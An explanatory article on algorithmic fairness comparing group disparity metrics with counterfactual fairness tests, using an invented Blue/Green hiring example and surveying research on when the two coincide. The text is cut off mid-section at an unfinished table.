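# Group disparity metrics and counterfactual fairness tests: what each shows, what each misses, and how to use them together

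## What do group disparities and counterfactual tests measure?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat people of different races, sexes, ages and other groups. Employers, lenders, courts and child welfare agencies use statistical models to predict, for instance, whether an applicant would do a job well or a borrower would repay a loan, and then act on the prediction. Researchers check such models in two main ways. Group disparity metrics compare rates between groups, such as the shares of women and men whom a model recommends for interview, and anyone who holds the records can calculate them. In a counterfactual test, an evaluator asks whether the decision about a single person would have been different had that person belonged to another group. Records alone cannot answer this because they show only the decision made about the person as a member of their actual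 group. The evaluator has to construct the missing case, and there is more than one way to do it.

The protected attribute is the characteristic, such as race or sex, by which evaluators compare groups. Courts consider its causal role as well as rates. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) notes that a plaintiff who alleges disparate treatment must show a causal connection between the attribute and the decision. A difference in rates does not establish that connection by itself.

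### Rates from the record

In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, Blue and Green, and selects the applicants that its software, Model 1, marks positive. The example assumes that the company knows which applicants were qualified, including those it rejected. Among the Blue applicants, 500 are qualified, and Model 1 selects 500, of whom 400 are qualified. Among the Green applicants, 400 are qualified, and Model 1 selects 300, of whom 240 are qualified.

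Write A for an applicant's group, Y for the outcome (1 if qualified, 0 if not) and Ŷ for the model's decision (1 if it selects the applicant). The vertical bar in the formulas means "among those with". Four rates describe each group a:

- Selection rate, the share of the group that receives the positive decision: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a).
- True positive rate, the share of the group's qualified members whom the model selects: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a).
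- False positive rate, the share of its unqualified members whom the model selects: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a).
- Positive predictive value, the share of its selected members who are qualified: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a).

| Model 1 | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| True positive rate | 400 / 500 = 80% | 240 / 400 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 60 / 600 = 10% |
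| Positive predictive value | 400 / 500 = 80% | 240 / 300 = 80% |

An observed disparity is a difference between groups in any such rate. Model 1 has disparities of 20 percentage points in selection rate, 20 points in true positive rate and 10 points in false positive rate, but none in positive predictive value. Its overall accuracy is nearly the same for both groups, at 80% for Blue applicants and 78% for Green applicants.

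The rates disagree because they have different denominators, and people on different sides of a decision care about different ones. The true positive rate is calculated among applicants who can do the job, and the false positive rate among those who can't. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of definitions, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) associate these rates with the viewpoint of the people being evaluated. A qualified applicant would want to know their chance of selection, which is 60% for Green applicants and 80% for Blue applicants. Positive predictive value is calculated among the applicants selected, and on the day of the decision the employer knows only who was selected. Four in five of the people Model 1 selects from each group can do the job, so a manager who looked only at the new hires would not notice a problem.

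A dispute over COMPAS, a tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending, was about this choice of denominator. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were twice as likely to have been wrongly labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, answered that among people with a higher-risk label, about the same proportion of each race was rearrested. Both calculations were correct. Whether a false positive harms or helps someone also depends on the setting. In court it can mean detention, but in Model 1 it means getting a job. Green's lower false positive rate is therefore another disadvantage, because an unqualified Blue applicant is twice as likely to be hired as an unqualified Green one.

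A fairness criterion turns a rate into a requirement. Demographic parity demands equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = Blue) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = Green).

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), demands equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = Blue) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = Green), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

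In other words, once we know whether an applicant is qualified, knowing the applicant's group should not help us predict the decision. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires only equal true positive rates. Model 1 does not meet any of the three criteria.

Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity, and both apply to the example. The company could satisfy demographic parity by choosing Blue applicants carefully and Green applicants at random, as long as it selected the same percentage of each. Demographic parity would also rule out a perfect model, since software that selected exactly the qualified people would take 50% of Blue and 40% of Green. Equalized odds always permits the perfect model. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that the outcome may be missing or badly measured, perhaps more badly for one group. This would distort error rates but not selection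 rates, which are calculated without the outcome. One might also favor demographic parity because one regards the gap in qualification as a product of injustice and does not want a criterion that takes it as given.

A company cannot always equalize every measure in the table. Suppose it adjusted Model 1 so that Green applicants faced Blue's error rates. The model would then select 80% of the 400 qualified Green applicants (320 people) and 20% of the 600 unqualified ones (120 people). Positive predictive value for Green would fall to 320 / 440, or about 73%, against 80% for Blue. The values differ because the groups have different base rates, or shares of applicants who are qualified: 50% for Blue and 40% for Green. When base rates differ, a model cannot satisfy both equalized odds and equal positive predictive value except in extreme cases, such as when its predictions are perfect.

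This arithmetic needs only three columns of data: group, decision and outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they ignore the other features and how the model works. Outsiders often have to use oblivious measures because they can rarely inspect a commercial model. But Hardt and colleagues prove that there can be two situations that no oblivious test can tell apart, even though they differ in causal structure and in how fair they seem intuitively. For example, the table for Model 1 is equally consistent with software that deducts points for being Green and software that never receives the applicant's group but relies on a credential that fewer Green applicants hold.

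### Causal graphs and structural equations

To tell such cases apart, an analyst needs to specify which variables influence which others. In a causal graph, each point represents a variable, and each arrow represents an assumption that one variable directly influences another. A missing arrow represents an assumption that there is no direct influence.

Mitchell and colleagues draw a deliberately simple graph for hiring. In the graph, race influences education, which influences the hiring decision, so education is a mediator, a variable through which the protected attribute affects the decision. Race also affects the decision directly. Socioeconomic status at birth affects both education and hiring. Race does not cause it in the graph, but the two are associated because one long historical process produced both. Socioeconomic status is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences the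 decision and is associated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. A difference in hiring rates can include a direct effect of race, an indirect effect through mediators and a spurious effect through confounders. With enough assumptions, an analyst can divide Model 1's 20-point selection gap among the three.

Confounders can hide an effect as well as create the appearance of one. Makhlouf and colleagues show this with an invented system that decides which teachers to fire. It uses two facts, the school's neighbourhood (rich or poor) and the level at which the teacher's class started the year (high or low). The starting level serves as the protected attribute, because teachers should not be fired for the pupils they were assigned. Half the schools are in rich neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes start high, and half are in poor neighbourhoods, where 80% start low. In rich neighbourhoods,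 the system fires 25% of teachers with low-level classes and 6.75% of those with high-level classes. In poor neighbourhoods, it fires 1% and 2% respectively.

In the records, the firing rate is 5.8% both for teachers with low-level classes and for teachers with high-level ones, so there is no observed disparity. If every teacher had a low-level class, wherever she works, the firing rate would be the plain average of 1% and 25%, which is 13%. If every teacher had a high-level class, it would be the average of 2% and 6.75%, about 4.4%. This difference doesn't show up in the records because low-level classes occur mostly in poor neighbourhoods, where the system hardly fires anyone.

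A graph shows only that one variable affects another, while structural equations also specify how and by how much. Each equation gives a variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a background factor, which stands for everything relevant that the graph leaves out. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) gives a simple example. A university grants tenure based only on the number of publications and refuses it to Clara, a mother with 12 papers. Álvarez and Ruggieri note, from research on academic careers, that parenthood holds back women's publishing more than men's. If that difference is six papers, a mother's output is U − 6 and a father's is U, where the background factor U covers talent, effort, field, luck and other influences.

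### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known causal definition of fairness comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would be the same had the person's protected attribute been different, with the causal consequences of that difference carried through. Formally, for a person with features x who belongs to group a,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a),

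for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. Here Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction the model would make if something had set the person's attribute to a′ and everything downstream had followed. What stands to the right of the bar is identical on both sides. The evidence always concerns the actual person, a member of group a with features x, and the only difference is the world in which the model makes its prediction.

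Kusner and colleagues compute the right-hand side in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer the person's background factors from what the record contains. Clara has 12 papers and is a mother, so her U is 18.
2. Action: change the attribute. Replace Clara's gender in the model with "male" and leave U alone.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on the attribute. A father with a U of 18 has 18 papers, and the tenure rule then runs on that number.

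The same university has just given tenure to Vincent, who has 18 papers. On these assumptions, it would have given tenure to a male Clara, so its rule is not counterfactually fair to her, even though it counts only papers. In real data, the first step usually yields a range of plausible background factors, each with a probability, rather than a single number, which is why the definition compares probabilities.

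Clara's case also shows why deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Any feature that the attribute influences can carry that influence into the prediction. Kusner and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the attribute does not influence, directly or indirectly. Few recorded facts about a person meet that condition when the attribute is race or sex, so Kusner and colleagues estimate the background factors and predict from those.

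"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its definition by predicting first-year grades from survey data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. Its causal model assumes that a student's knowledge, which the survey didn't record, affects entrance exam scores, earlier grades and first-year grades, and that race and sex also affect all three. The paper uses this model to generate counterfactual versions of the students. Changing race shifted the predictions of a standard model that used every feature and, to a lesser extent, those of a blind model that left out race and sex. Changing sex had almost no effect on either, because the estimated link from sex to exam scores and earlier grades was very weak. Two counterfactually fair models were modestly less accurate, with typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.873 for the standard model and 0.894 for the blind one. The comparison assumes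 that the causal graph is correct, and no amount of data could fully confirm the model's equations.

Counterfactual fairness applies to each person, so it is stricter than requiring that the attribute have no effect on average. A model could treat half the population worse for being Green and the other half better by the same amount, and the average effect would be zero. An evaluator can summarise the individual results across a dataset by counting how many decisions flip. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two such measures. The positive switch rate is the share of people with a negative decision who would receive a positive one in their counterfactual version. The negative switch rate is the share who would lose a positive decision.

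### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has other uses in this field, and they are easy to confuse. Consider one of the 160 qualified Green applicants whom Model 1 turns away. A paired test checks whether the model would have selected her if the same file had carried a Blue name. A causal-model estimate, made by Kusner's three steps or a similar method, addresses whether the model would have selected her if she had been Blue all along, with whatever schooling and work history would have followed. A third question is whether she would have done the job well if the company had hired her. This is about a decision counterfactual, which changes the hiring decision but not her group.

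In a paired test, the evaluator changes only the group signal in an input, such as the name, and compares the model's two outputs. Social scientists tested human employers this way long before anyone tested software. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out résumés under different names, so *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) classes their correspondence study as an "all else equal" comparison. Someone can actually change the name on a résumé, whereas it is hard to define what would be different "if she had been white." Some statisticians accept only counterfactuals based on changes that someone could make. Kusner and colleagues interpret such name experiments as tests of one aspect of race, the perception of it.

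*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a related audit that neutralises the proxies for group in an applicant's data and measures how much the score changes. The audit is easy to run because it needs no causal model, only the ability to submit queries. It tests only whether the scorer's own use of those proxies changed a particular decision.

When a test changes one attribute and holds everything else fixed, the altered file may not describe any real person. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that flipping a loan applicant's race while keeping the postcode can produce a combination that rarely or never occurs in the population. The paper instead matches the applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar finances, but it disclaims any causal interpretation of the match.

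A more serious problem is that some models pass a paired test automatically because they don't use the attribute being switched. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) imagine a bank whose model uses only salary and account balance, and which rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. Switching her recorded gender cannot change the result. But under a causal model in which gender affects both figures, her male counterpart has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, and the bank's model may well treat him differently.

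A paired test and a causal-model estimate can give opposite results for the same two models. In a hypothetical example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. A car insurer that prices on colour alone overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that uses both colour and race does not, because its model can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race. A paired test changes race in the file and leaves the car red. The colour-only model passes because its price stays the same, while the other model fails because it now subtracts the wrong amount and its price changes. A causal-model estimate lets the colour preference change along with race, and by that estimate the colour-only model is unfair and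 the other is fair.

Neither answer is a mistake. Álvarez and Ruggieri treat the difference as a choice of comparator, the real or imagined person with whom a court or auditor compares the complainant. Clara's complaint fails if the comparator is Mike, a man who also had 12 papers and didn't get tenure ("all else equal"), but holds if it is Vincent ("with the appropriate adjustments being made"). Álvarez and Ruggieri don't call either comparator correct, because each reflects a different view of what equal treatment should undo. A paired test comes closer to measuring whether the decision-maker reacts to group membership itself, while a causal-model estimate also includes how group membership affected the person before the decision.

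The term "counterfactual fairness" often refers both to tests that change only the sensitive attribute and to tests that also change the features it influences. Google's machine learning course unit *Fairness* defines it as the same prediction for two examples that are identical except for the sensitive attribute. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, illustrates the term with a loan applicant whose other attributes all stay constant, but then says the definition rests on structural causal models, in which those attributes would generally change too. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) is more careful, noting that gender influences job opportunities, so a person's counterpart of another gender would probably differ in other ways. Readers of a claim that a model is "counterfactually fair" therefore need to know whether the evaluator let other features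 change. Counterfactual explanations, which are different from both tests, present a similar case that received a different outcome, usually to show a rejected applicant what would have had to differ.

A decision counterfactual varies the decision and treats what happens afterwards as the effect, whereas Kusner's definition treats the attribute as the cause and the decision as the effect. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) studies a child welfare hotline where a model helps staff decide which calls to investigate. The recorded outcome is whether someone reports the family again within six months, which an investigation can change. The paper therefore defines Y⁰ as the outcome that would have occurred without an investigation, and measures the model against that. For instance, the counterfactual true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰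 = 1), is the share of cases the model flags among those that would have led to a new report without an investigation.

Group comparisons can also use counterfactual outcomes. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) defines counterfactual equalized odds, which for pretrial release would compare error rates for black and white defendants who would not reoffend if released, whether or not a judge released them. These rates can differ from those calculated from recorded outcomes. Hiring raises a similar problem because a company normally sees only the work of the people it hires. For the 1,200 applicants whom Model 1 rejects, "qualified" already means that they would have done the job well if hired.

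## When do counterfactual fairness and equal group rates coincide?

Demographic parity needs only a count of decisions in each group, while counterfactual fairness needs a causal model that someone has to build and defend. If the two always agreed, auditors could skip the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two are roughly equivalent. Silva (2024), who wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness with three colleagues, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that neither property implies the other.

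### The argument for equivalence

Rosenblatt and Witter first argue that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. They assume that the model predicts from background factors U, as Kusner's method does, and that U is independent of the protected attribute. We could then learn nothing about an applicant's U from knowing that she is Green. They consider this independence essential to counterfactual fairness because background factors represent what people deserve credit for, and it would be troubling if that depended on race.

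The proof takes the counterfactual prediction for each kind of person in group a and averages over all the feature values x that occur in the group, weighted by how common they are:

Σₓ P(X = x | A = a) · P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y).

The last step holds because U and A are independent. The same averaging for the actual group gives P(Ŷ(A←a) = y). Counterfactual fairness makes the two predictions equal for every x, so their averages are also equal and both groups receive the same distribution of predictions. Kusner and colleagues had already proved a version of this, in an appendix to their paper, for background factors that can be calculated exactly from a person's record.

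The second half argues the converse. It starts with any model that satisfies demographic parity and treats the model's output, u, as the background factor. It then defines a new predictor that returns u. Demographic parity makes u independent of the attribute. Changing the attribute while holding u fixed doesn't change the prediction, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

Rosenblatt and Witter then compared six methods on the law school data, with four groups defined by race and sex. Three were their versions of methods from Kusner's paper. The first left out race and sex, the second predicted from estimated knowledge, and the third predicted from residuals, the part of each grade or test score that race and sex did not explain. Two simpler methods used no causal graph and adjusted predictions within each group, one by standardising them and the other by matching percentiles. The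 sixth was an ordinary linear model with every feature. In the table, a p-value close to 0 is strong evidence that predictions differed between the groups.

| Method | Typical error | p-value for group differences |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| Residuals | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Standardising within groups | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Percentiles within groups | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
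| Estimated knowledge | 0.936 | 0.951 |

The two simple adjustments achieved parity with less error than the knowledge model, the only causal method that achieved it. This is a fair argument against building an elaborate causal model when parity is the only goal, but it is weaker evidence about counterfactual fairness. Silva objects that Kusner's paper argued against simply leaving out race and sex, and that the paper's own simplest method uses only features the protected attribute does not influence. The residual method may also have failed to achieve parity only because its causal model was wrong.

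To compare predictions for individuals, Rosenblatt and Witter drew 40 black men at random and looked at how each method ranked them. The simple adjustments necessarily kept the order given by the all-features model, while the knowledge model changed it. Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that fair methods should preserve the order within each group. But the result also counts against the claim in their title, because demographic parity constrains only the distribution of predictions in a group, not which person gets which prediction.

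### From counterfactual fairness to equal rates

Silva accepts the first half of the argument for causal graphs in which nothing links the attribute to the background factors. That half fails when a model uses something associated with the attribute but not caused by it, such as socioeconomic status at birth in the hiring graph of Mitchell and colleagues. Suppose a company selects all applicants from wealthy families and no others, and that 50% of Blue applicants and 30% of Green applicants come from such families. In that graph, changing an applicant's group doesn't change her family's wealth, so it doesn't change the decision. The rule is therefore counterfactually fair, but it selects 50% of Blue applicants and 30% of Green applicants, the same rates as Model 1. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that counterfactually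 fair image classifiers can similarly fail to satisfy equalized odds.

Kusner and colleagues knew that their definition allows such rules. They answered that anyone who finds the result wrong should reconsider which attributes count as protected. For instance, if race is protected, the mother's race should be too.

The way people enter a dataset can create the same problem, even when nothing else in the graph causes the attribute. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, explain this with the law school data. Counterfactual fairness guarantees demographic parity there only if the men who applied would have looked like the women who applied, had they been born female. In the 1950s, many of those men would not have gone to college if they had been women. Rosenblatt and Witter cite this paper as an independent proof that counterfactual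 fairness implies demographic parity, but its result is conditional. If sex is as good as random in the general population, then all truly counterfactually fair predictors satisfy parity in the dataset if and only if the two groups of applicants are comparable in this sense, a condition statisticians call ignorability.

Fawkes and colleagues show that ignorability fails for sex in the Adult dataset, an extract from the US census that fairness researchers often use. Women were about 0.475 times as likely as men to be in the dataset. If ignorability held, each woman's chance of inclusion would be 0.475 times the chance she would have had as a man, and so at most 0.475. But the dataset includes everyone in the census who met fixed criteria, such as earning more than 100 dollars a year, so a woman who met them had a chance of 1.

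### From equal rates to counterfactual fairness

The second half of the argument fails even without confounding or selection. If a company hires 50% of each group, it may be that no decision depends on group, or that half the applicants would be hired only if they were Blue and the other half only if they were Green. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) use a two-variable example of this kind, then prove more generally that counterfactual fairness implies certain statistical independences, but no set of independences limits how often a prediction would change with the attribute.

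Silva's counterexample uses a continuous score. Let X₀ be the test score that a person would get as a Blue applicant, and X₁ the score that the same person would get as a Green applicant. Both are normally distributed, with means μ₀ and μ₁, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and correlation ρ. Group membership is unconfounded, as if a coin toss had decided it. The model standardises each person's actual score X within their own group:

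Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

In both groups, Ŷ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so demographic parity holds wherever the company sets its cut-off. Apart from a rescaling, this is the first of Rosenblatt and Witter's two simple adjustments.

Now take a Blue applicant with a standardised score of z. We do not know what she would have scored as a Green applicant, but under the normal distribution her counterfactual standardised score has a mean of ρz and a variance of 1 − ρ². Counterfactual fairness requires that score to equal z, which is guaranteed only if ρ = 1.

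If the company selects everyone with a standardised score above 1.5, it takes about 7% of each group. An applicant with a score of 2 gets the job as a Blue applicant. Her chance of getting it as a Green applicant depends on ρ:

- If ρ = 1, she is certain to get it.
- If ρ = 0.5, her chance is about 28%.
- If ρ = 0, her chance is about 7%, the same as anyone's.

Nobody can estimate ρ from data, because no applicant takes the test both as a Blue and as a Green. Even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups would reveal only one of each person's two scores. Analysts can sometimes bound such quantities, but here equal rates are compatible with very different values of ρ.

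Causal models often settle this question by assumption. Clara's tenure case assumed that motherhood means six fewer papers for every woman, which amounts to setting ρ = 1. Silva gives the equation X = A + ε, where a person's ε is the same whichever group they belong to. The predictor X − A equals ε, so it is counterfactually fair, and it also satisfies demographic parity. But this result depends on the equation, and a model in which each person has a different ε for each group can fit the same data and experimental results equally well.

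This also explains what is wrong with Rosenblatt and Witter's short proof. Their u is a number the analyst calculates, whereas Kusner's background factors are supposed to be real causes of a person's features. Calling the model's output "u" does not establish what the applicant's test score would have been in the other group. Rosenblatt and Witter do say that they let the analyst build any causal model, and they acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is given. An auditor cannot choose just any model, because how group membership affects test scores is a fact about the applicants.

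### How the data arose determines which metric matches

A more limited correspondence may still be useful. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, separate the features that the attribute influences from those that it does not. In their account, a counterfactually fair model depends only on the uninfluenced features. Which group metric the model satisfies depends on whether those features are associated with the group in the dataset and, if so, how the association arose. Anthis and Veitch work through three cases.

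**Measurement error.** Suppose a court wants to predict reoffending, but its records show only crimes that were reported and prosecuted. Suppose also that race affects who gets prosecuted but not who commits crimes. The features that race does not influence then have the same distribution in every group, so a counterfactually fair model, which uses only those features, satisfies demographic parity. It need not satisfy equalized odds on the recorded outcomes. Among people with no recorded offence, the group that police watch less closely includes more uncaught offenders, so an accurate model will flag more of its members and appear to have a higher false positive rate for them.

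**Selection on the label.** Suppose a hospital uses laboratory results to predict a disease, and its data cover only people who were tested. Sick people and richer people are more likely to be tested. Among those tested, the disease may then be more common in poorer patients, because they seldom get a test unless they are ill. If so, a counterfactually fair model will flag a larger share of poorer patients, which violates demographic parity. But among patients who have the disease, and among those who do not, wealth is statistically independent of the features it does not influence, so the model satisfies equalized odds.

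**Selection on predictors.** Suppose a bank has repayment records only for its own customers, and people choose the bank partly because of their finances and partly because of their group. Finances will then differ between groups, but customers with the same finances are still equally likely to repay, whatever their group. The matching metric is calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of positive outcomes in each group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that the share of positive outcomes among those accepted (the positive predictive value) is equal across groups, and so is the share among those rejected.

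In the third case, the match is narrower than the theorem suggests, because it holds for a score that gives each person's actual probability of repaying but not for every decision based on such a score. People with the same uninfluenced features have the same chance of repaying, but a yes-or-no decision can treat people with different chances alike. Suppose the bank approves everyone with a 60% or a 90% chance of repaying. If most approved Blue customers have a 90% chance and most approved Green customers have a 60% chance, positive predictive value will differ between the groups even though no decision depends on group.

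All three cases rest on the same assumptions:

- **The attribute is unconfounded.** It shares no cause with the features or the outcome.
- **The association is purely spurious.** Group membership and the outcome are associated in the data, but neither affects the other. Once we know a person's group, only the uninfluenced features tell us anything more about the outcome.
- **No effects cancel exactly.** If the attribute influences the prediction, that influence shows up as a statistical association. The technical name for this is faithfulness.

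Anthis and Veitch tested the correspondence on the Adult data with an artificial protected attribute, which they assigned to half the records. In that half, they changed the recorded race to "Other" with 80% probability, so that the attribute influenced a feature. They then made three biased datasets, one for each case. To make counterfactually fair predictions, they applied an ordinary model to each person twice, once as a member of each group, and averaged the two results. The table shows the gaps between groups in percentage points, ignoring their direction.

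| Bias added to the data | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.05 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection on the label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each dataset, the gap nearly disappeared only for the metric that the theory predicts. The fair predictor also did well when tested on data without the added bias. Its accuracy on that data was 82.0% after training on data with measurement error, compared with 80.3% for a model that used the attribute directly. With selection on the label, the accuracies were 86.6% and 85.7%, and with selection on predictors, the two models were almost equally accurate.

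These results illustrate the theorem more than they test it in the world, because Anthis and Veitch themselves added the biases to the data. The experiment also tests only whether a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies the group metric, whereas an auditor would want to infer counterfactual fairness from the metric.

### What an auditor has to defend

An auditor who uses a group metric as a stand-in for counterfactual fairness must first explain why the groups' outcomes differ in the data. In the hiring example, fewer Green applicants are qualified. Measurement error can't explain this difference, because the company knows which applicants are qualified. If qualified Green people were less likely to apply, this would be a case of selection on the label, and the metric to check would be equalized odds, which Model 1 fails.

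If instead people applied partly because of their experience and partly because of their group, the case would be selection on predictors, and calibration would be the matching metric. Model 1 nearly satisfies calibration, since its positive predictive value is the same for both groups, and 20% of rejected Blue applicants and 23% of rejected Green applicants are qualified. The same table therefore counts against Model 1 under one account of the applicant pool and mostly in its favour under the other. On a third account, if being Green reduces a person's schooling and schooling makes people better at the job, the association is not purely spurious, and none of the three matches applies.

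Showing that a system is not counterfactually fair takes fewer assumptions than showing that it is. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) discusses graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in 1973. If nothing confounds sex and there is no selection bias, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, so this gap is enough to reject counterfactual fairness. The definition counts every effect of sex, including its effect on which department people apply to. A test that finds no gap does not establish that a system is counterfactually fair. For the narrower question of whether sex directly affected admissions, Bhadane and colleagues call fairness "undecidable" when the data pass the statistical test.

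The auditor also has to rule out exact cancellation before inferring counterfactual fairness from a passed test. Researchers usually assume there is none because effects are unlikely to cancel perfectly by chance. However, Silva's standardised score cancels them by design, since it subtracts each group's average. Training a model to equalise a group metric may have a similar effect, and Anthis and Veitch recommend such training as a way to achieve counterfactual fairness. The assumption is therefore hardest to defend for models already adjusted to pass the test.

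Checking which inputs the model uses may be more informative. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in almost every causal model with only discrete variables, a function is counterfactually fair if and only if it uses only features the attribute does not influence. If the attribute influences every available feature, usually only a model that gives everyone the same prediction is counterfactually fair.

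## What can a counterfactual analysis reveal behind group rates?

The selection rates for Model 1 don't show why it selects fewer Green applicants. Suppose the company finds that the model gives a lot of weight to a professional certificate.

| Model 1 | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Share holding the certificate | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate with the certificate | 70% | 60% |
| Selection rate without it | 20% | 10% |
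| Overall selection rate | 50% | 30% |

Green applicants are less likely to hold the certificate, and the software selects them 10 points less often than Blue applicants with the same certificate status. A counterfactual analysis can show how much each disadvantage contributes to the 20-point gap.

### Splitting a selection gap

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, sort the variables in a causal graph into the protected attribute, the decision, the mediators W and the confounders Z. In the hiring example, the certificate is the only mediator, and we can assume that there are no confounders. The method starts with the Blue applicants and turns them into the Green applicants one change at a time:

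1. As they are, the software selects 50% of Blue applicants.
2. Suppose the software treated them as Green but they kept their own certificates. It would select 60% of the 60% who hold one and 10% of the 40% who don't, which makes 40%.
3. Suppose their certificates also changed to what they would have been if these applicants had been Green. Only 40% would hold one, and the selection rate would fall to 30%.
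4. Replace these people with the actual Green applicants. The rate stays at 30%, because without confounders the two groups differ in no other relevant way.

The direct effect (step 2) is −10 points. The indirect effect through the certificate (step 3) adds another −10 points. The spurious effect (step 4) is zero here.

To write this as a formula, let B and G stand for Blue and Green. Ŷ(G) is the decision a person would receive if they had been Green, with all the consequences. Ŷ(G, W_B) is the decision if the software treated the person as Green but their mediators were as they would be for a Blue person. Zhang and Bareinboim define three effects:

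- Direct: DE(B→G) = P(Ŷ(G, W_B) = 1 | B) − P(Ŷ(B) = 1 | B)
- Indirect: IE(G→B) = P(Ŷ(G, W_B) = 1 | B) − P(Ŷ(G) = 1 | B)
- Spurious: SE(G→B) = P(Ŷ(G) = 1 | B) − P(Ŷ(G) = 1 | G)

The gap, Green minus Blue, is then

P(Ŷ = 1 | G) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B) = DE(B→G) − IE(G→B) − SE(G→B).

The indirect and spurious effects have minus signs because they run in the opposite direction, from Green to Blue. In Model 1, IE(G→B) is what applicants would gain if the software treated them as Green but they had the certificates they would have as Blue. This gain is 40% − 30%, or +10 points, so the certificate contributes −10 points to the gap. The total gap is −10 − 10 − 0 = −20 points.

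The direction of the comparison matters when having the certificate changes the selection rate by different amounts in the two groups. Imagine a variant of Model 1 that selects 45% of Green applicants with the certificate and 20% of those without it. The overall Green rate is still 30%. Treating Blue applicants as Green would lower their selection rate by 15 points. Giving them the certificates they would have had as Green applicants, while still treating them as Blue, would lower it by 10. These add up to 25 points, although the gap is only 20. The formula instead gives a direct effect of −15 and a certificate effect of −5, which together match the gap. Zhang and Bareinboim also give a mirror-image formula that starts from the Green applicants, and here it gives −10 for each effect. Both splits are correct, but they describe effects on different people, so an analyst needs to say which one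 they used. For Model 1, the two formulas agree because being Green lowers the selection rate by 10 points with or without the certificate.

Although these definitions refer to events that never happened, an analyst can estimate them from ordinary records if the graph is right and includes every confounder. The direct effect, for example, is

Σ [P(Ŷ = 1 | G, w, z) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B, w, z)] · P(w | B, z) · P(z | B),

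where the sum runs over all values w and z of the mediators and confounders. In other words, the analyst compares Green and Blue people who are alike in every recorded respect, then weights the differences by how common each type of person is among Blue applicants. In Model 1, this is −10 × 60% + −10 × 40% = −10 points. If the graph leaves out some confounders, an analyst may be able to give only a range for each effect, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does.

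"Direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through any mediator in the graph. If the software also used years of experience and the company left it out of the graph, the effect of group through experience would count as direct.

Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the spurious effect with a company that hires all highly educated applicants and nobody else. In their example, education makes people less religious, and the hiring rates of believers and non-believers differ by 100 percentage points. Changing an applicant's religion would not change her education, so it would not change the hiring decision. In a simulation with 5,000 applicants, measures of the total, direct and indirect effects of religion were all close to zero, while the spurious effect accounted for the entire gap.

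### Equal rates that hide unequal treatment

Now suppose the company replaces Model 1 with Model 2, which treats Blue applicants the same as before but selects more Green applicants.

| Model 2 | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
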